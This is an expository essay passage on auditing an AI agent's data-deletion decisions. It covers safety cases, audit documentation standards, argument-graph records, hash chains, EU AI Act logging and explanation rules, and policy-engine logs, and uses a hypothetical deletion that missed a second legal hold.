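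According to the review, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The argument therefore had gaps that a reader could have seen, as well as a danger that it missed. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to find these problems but supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports.

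A single disaster cannot show whether safety cases work in general, since nobody holds an inquiry into the hazards that a good safety case removed. Haddon-Cave's review recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. It called for shorter documents that the people operating the system could understand, and a new name, "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Defenders of safety cases can reasonably blame the Nimrod disaster on work done badly, but an organization that relies on a record to catch careless work can't also assume that the people who write and review it will be careful.

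Some computer scientists have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check them. Patrick Graydon surveyed these proposals in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) and found it unclear whether formalization improves the arguments or is worth the effort. It can remove some reasoning errors, but it may also exclude reviewers who can't read logic, including the engineers most likely to notice a missing hazard. Graydon called for experiments to find out.

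John Rushby, a proponent of formal checking, gives the best reply in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013). Rushby separates doubts about the reasoning from doubts about what people know of the system and its hazards. Software can in principle deal with the first kind, which leaves human reviewers free to concentrate on the second, which Rushby considers the main challenge. The same approach would suit argument graphs. A program can confirm that the deletion follows from the five arguments, so the reviewer can spend the time looking for arguments missing from the graph.

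A firm could use closed cases to test whether reviewers would use the time that way. It could remove an argument such as F from a graph, recompute the outcome, and give the result to some staff as a graph and to others as text. Both groups would have access to the real register. The firm could then count how many people in each group open the register and find the second hold.

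## What must be stored, and what auditing standards and law require

A reviewer looking for a second hold has to know which register the agent searched, what it searched for and when. Financial auditors have a similar problem when they inspect or take over a colleague's work, and auditing standards set out in detail what the file must contain.

The British version of ISA 230, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), requires an audit file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand the procedures, their results, the evidence, and the main conclusions and judgments. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the American standard for audits of public companies, has nearly the same requirement, and the revised version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps it. Both standards also require the file to show who did the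 work, who reviewed it and when.

Under ISA 230, the reader in this test is an expert with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry. For the deletion case, the equivalent would be a compliance officer who knows how legal holds work but has never seen this customer's file.

Several of the more specific rules would suit an agent's records:

- Auditors must keep information on significant matters that contradicts their conclusion, and show how they dealt with it. In the deletion graph, this corresponds to the objections B and D and the replies to them.
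- ISA 230 warns that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time.
- An oral explanation is not enough on its own. Asking a model months later why it deleted the records would be weaker still, since the firm may have replaced the model by then.
- Nobody may remove anything from a completed file before its retention period ends. Under AS 1215, every addition needs a date, a name and a reason, and auditors keep the file for seven years.

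These standards govern auditors' files on financial statements, so they do not require a firm to document its agents' deletions. The rule on contradicting information covers only information the auditor has identified, so it would not have required the file to include F, the argument about a second hold.

ISA 230 says it is neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every matter they consider, and they may discard superseded drafts. A firm could likewise discard draft graphs that differ only in wording, but it should keep every graph that its gate rejected so that an auditor can see the failed attempts.

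### Recalculating and reperforming

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, distinguishes *recalculation*, which means checking the mathematical accuracy of information, from *reperformance*, which means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally carried out.

For an argument graph, recalculation means recomputing the grounded extension from the stored attacks and priorities. In reperformance, the auditor starts again from the customer's request, searches the register, examines the records, finds the policies that apply and builds a new graph.

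Recalculation would confirm the deletion even if a second hold existed. Reperformance could find that hold, but only if the auditor repeats the task and not just the agent's steps. If the agent searched the register for hold number H-17, repeating that search would return the same hold, so the auditor has to search by customer instead.

An auditor can find false claims by picking claims from the graph and comparing them with the register, but to find omissions, the auditor has to list every hold on the customer in the register and look for each one in the graph.

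AS 1105 allows auditors to test every item, specific items or a sample, and gives easy automation as one reason to test every item. A firm could therefore recalculate all its deletions overnight and have staff reperform perhaps 50 a month. If one deletion in 500 is wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 90% of the time, so staff should also pick risky cases, such as deletions for customers who have ever been under a hold. However, the error rate among those cases is a poor estimate of the overall rate, so the firm still needs the random sample.

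To reperform the decision months later, an auditor also needs the information as it stood when the agent acted. If the legal department overwrites its register, the auditor can't see what the agent could have found. Either the register has to keep its history, or the record has to include a dated extract from it.

The deleted files are harder to check because nobody can examine them again. A firm could hold files in quarantine for a few days and have staff check a random sample before final deletion. The delay would have to be short, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires erasure without undue delay where the right to erasure applies.

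### One request, two records

Suppose the firm's agent handled the request on 3 November 2026. A record that allows both checks might look like this:

| Item | Full record |
|---|---|
| Facts | Customer 4471 asked for deletion. The folder label is "billing". An inventory lists 14 chat transcripts and no invoices. Hold notice H-17 names the customer. The legal department released H-17 on 30 October. |
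| Sources | Request form, storage system, and the legal department's register, which the agent searched for "H-17" at 10:01. |
| Policy texts | Privacy policy version 6, retention policy version 3 and legal hold policy version 2, with a copy of each. |
| Arguments | A to E, each with the facts and rules it uses. |
| Successful attacks | B on A, D on A, C on B, E on D. |
| Failed attacks | A on B, A on D. |
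| Priorities | The retention and legal hold policies outrank the privacy policy. The general counsel set this ranking on 12 January 2026. The program compares arguments by the last-link principle. |
| Premises exempt from attack | The file inventory. |
| Semantics and result | Grounded extension: {A, C, E}. |
| Starting scores | None. |
| Software | Versions of the model, its settings, the prompts and the argumentation program, with the model's raw output. |
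| Action | The gate approved this graph at 10:02:05. The deletion tool removed 14 files at 10:02:07. |
| Human involvement | No review and no override. |

A second record of the same decision contains only the winning dispute tree:

- A: delete the records, because the privacy policy requires it.
  - B: keep them, because the retention policy covers invoices. Reply C: these are chat transcripts.
  - D: keep them, because a legal hold covers this customer. Reply E: the firm has released the hold.

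With the second record, an auditor can confirm that each objection in the tree has a reply, but cannot check:

1. whether the tree includes every argument that attacks A;
2. whether A's attacks on B and D failed because of a ranking, and who had approved that ranking;
3. whether the policies in force on 3 November required what A, B and D claim;
4. what evidence the agent had that the files were transcripts;
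5. which hold the firm released, and whether the agent looked for others;
6. whether the graph existed before the deletion and controlled it;
7. whether the same system would still delete the records if someone changed the graph or the case.

Of the missing details, the name of the semantics matters least here, because a complete finite tree for A gives the same answer under grounded and preferred semantics. The name would matter if the files had been invoices and neither the privacy policy nor the retention policy outranked the other.

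The search for "H-17" may be the most useful entry in the full record. The full record does not contain F either, but from this entry a reviewer can see that the agent looked up one hold and never searched for the customer.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) discusses two old meanings of "account": a financial record prepared according to fixed standards, and a story that justifies what someone did. The winning tree alone is an account in the second sense. The paper also describes accountability as a process in which one side gives information, the two sides debate it, and the other side reaches a judgment. A graph is useful in the debate, but without the facts and logs, the auditor can debate only the agent's version of events.

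If the graph uses scores, the record must also include every starting score and link weight, the source of each, the formula, the threshold for acting and the rule for ties. If someone overrides the agent, the record must include the original result, the change, and the person's name and reasons.

A record of "no review" is also hard to interpret without the rule for when a person must step in. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms often offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, but it argues that they need to show who reviews decisions, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next.

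If the firm keeps the model's raw output, an auditor can recompute the later steps even after the provider withdraws the model. But the record must not duplicate what the customer asked the firm to delete. The inventory could list each file's type, date and size without its text.

### Hash chains and signatures

The full record is useful only if nobody has quietly changed it since. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a secure function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

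1. Entry 1 records the search for "H-17".
2. Entry 2 records the gate's approval and includes the hash of entry 1.
3. Entry 3 records the deletion and includes the hash of entry 2.

If someone later edits entry 1 to make it look as if the agent searched for the customer, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Updating that copy to match changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3.

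A person who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries, without causing a mismatch. The firm can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. Any change to the entries up to that point would then conflict with the auditor's copy.

A *digital signature* adds evidence of who approved an entry. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the legal department signs its release of H-17, the auditor has evidence for E that does not come from the agent. The signature is much weaker evidence if the agent can use the department's key.

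Neither technique shows that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent wrote "no other holds exist" without searching for any, a hash chain would preserve that false statement. A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The firm could catch some of these omissions by comparing the storage system's own count of deletions with the agent's log. AS 1105 similarly requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information from a company, or the company's controls over both.

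### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and explanations for *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only handles deletion requests is probably not high-risk, but one that helps decide on loans could be.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules in July 2026. The table shows the amended dates. A *provider* develops a system or has it developed, and a *deployer* uses it.

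| Article | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months. | same dates |
| 26 | Deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months. | same dates |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected. | 2 August 2026, for most of Annex III |

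As of December 2026, the logging rules do not apply yet. Many existing systems will remain exempt after the rules take effect, because the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A firm that updates its agent every few weeks would need its version history to show whether its design has changed significantly since the relevant date.

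*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official text, requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes and to monitoring the system. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list of log contents, which includes the database searched and the people who verified the result. Both entries would be useful in the logs of an agent that consults a register of legal holds.

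*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues for a broader reading of Article 12. It says that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is a good reason to log who could have stopped a decision, but Article 12 does not explicitly require this.

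Articles 19 and 26, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, set a minimum retention period of six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. Six months is short for an audit trail, because a firm that kept only the minimum may have nothing to show if a court asks about a deletion two years later.

The right to an explanation is closer to what an argument graph provides. *Article 86*, in the Commission's text, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements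 of the decision.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on this right before December 2027. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, it remains overshadowed by the GDPR.

The leading case on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description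 of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which balances the interests and decides what the customer may see. The company therefore cannot assume its full record will stay private.

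Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is the best approach for meeting the law's transparency requirements. However, none of these provisions requires an argument graph, and the 2025 ruling supports only part of their case. A graph can show which principles the firm applied if a program executed it, but not if a model wrote it afterwards, however persuasive it is. Even an executed graph may be too detailed for a customer, who would be better served by a short summary of the objections and the facts that would change the outcome. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, and such a summary would help with that.

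The GDPR requires a firm that refuses a deletion request to give its reasons within a month, whether or not it used AI. The accepted attackers of A would supply those reasons.

EU rules contain little that is specific to agents. The 2026 amendment lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies in the codes for organisations that assess AI systems, but Article 12 has no separate list of what an agent must log. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on several of its requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 26. These guidelines could specify whether an agent's log must include its searches, its rejected tool calls and the policy versions it used.

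### Policy-engine logs and compliance proofs

A firm may not need a graph for every decision, since an auditor can rerun some decisions from a log. A *policy engine* is a program that decides from written rules whether other software should allow an action. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, can log the time, rule consulted, input, result and policy version for each decision. An auditor can then rerun the decision with the same policies and input, provided the record also includes any outside data the rules fetched during the decision.

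Such a log is easy to produce and rerun. But if the engine returned "allow" for the deletion, the auditor would have to read the rules to learn that the retention policy and the legal hold had counted against deletion. A log that records only breaches also leaves out the reasons for them. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of two driverless taxis that break the same speed limit, one to save time and the other because its passenger has a medical emergency. They argue that detecting the violation is not enough, because only the reasons distinguish a justified exception from an ordinary breach.

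A *formal proof of compliance* derives from stated facts and policies that the action was permitted. A small program can check every step. In classical logic, a proof remains valid when someone adds facts, so it cannot rely on the absence of an objection. If a policy forbids deleting records under a hold, the firm can prove that the deletion was permitted only by including the premise "no hold covers these records" or deriving it from a list of holds that it states is complete.

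This is an advantage over the graph, in which nobody has to state that F is missing. An auditor who reads the proof's premises sees the claim that a second hold would make false. But the proof doesn't have to show which policies conflicted or why one prevailed. A firm could combine the two approaches by requiring argument E to include the premise "the register contains no other hold on this customer", along with the search that supports it. For requests that involve no conflict, the policy engine's log would probably be enough.
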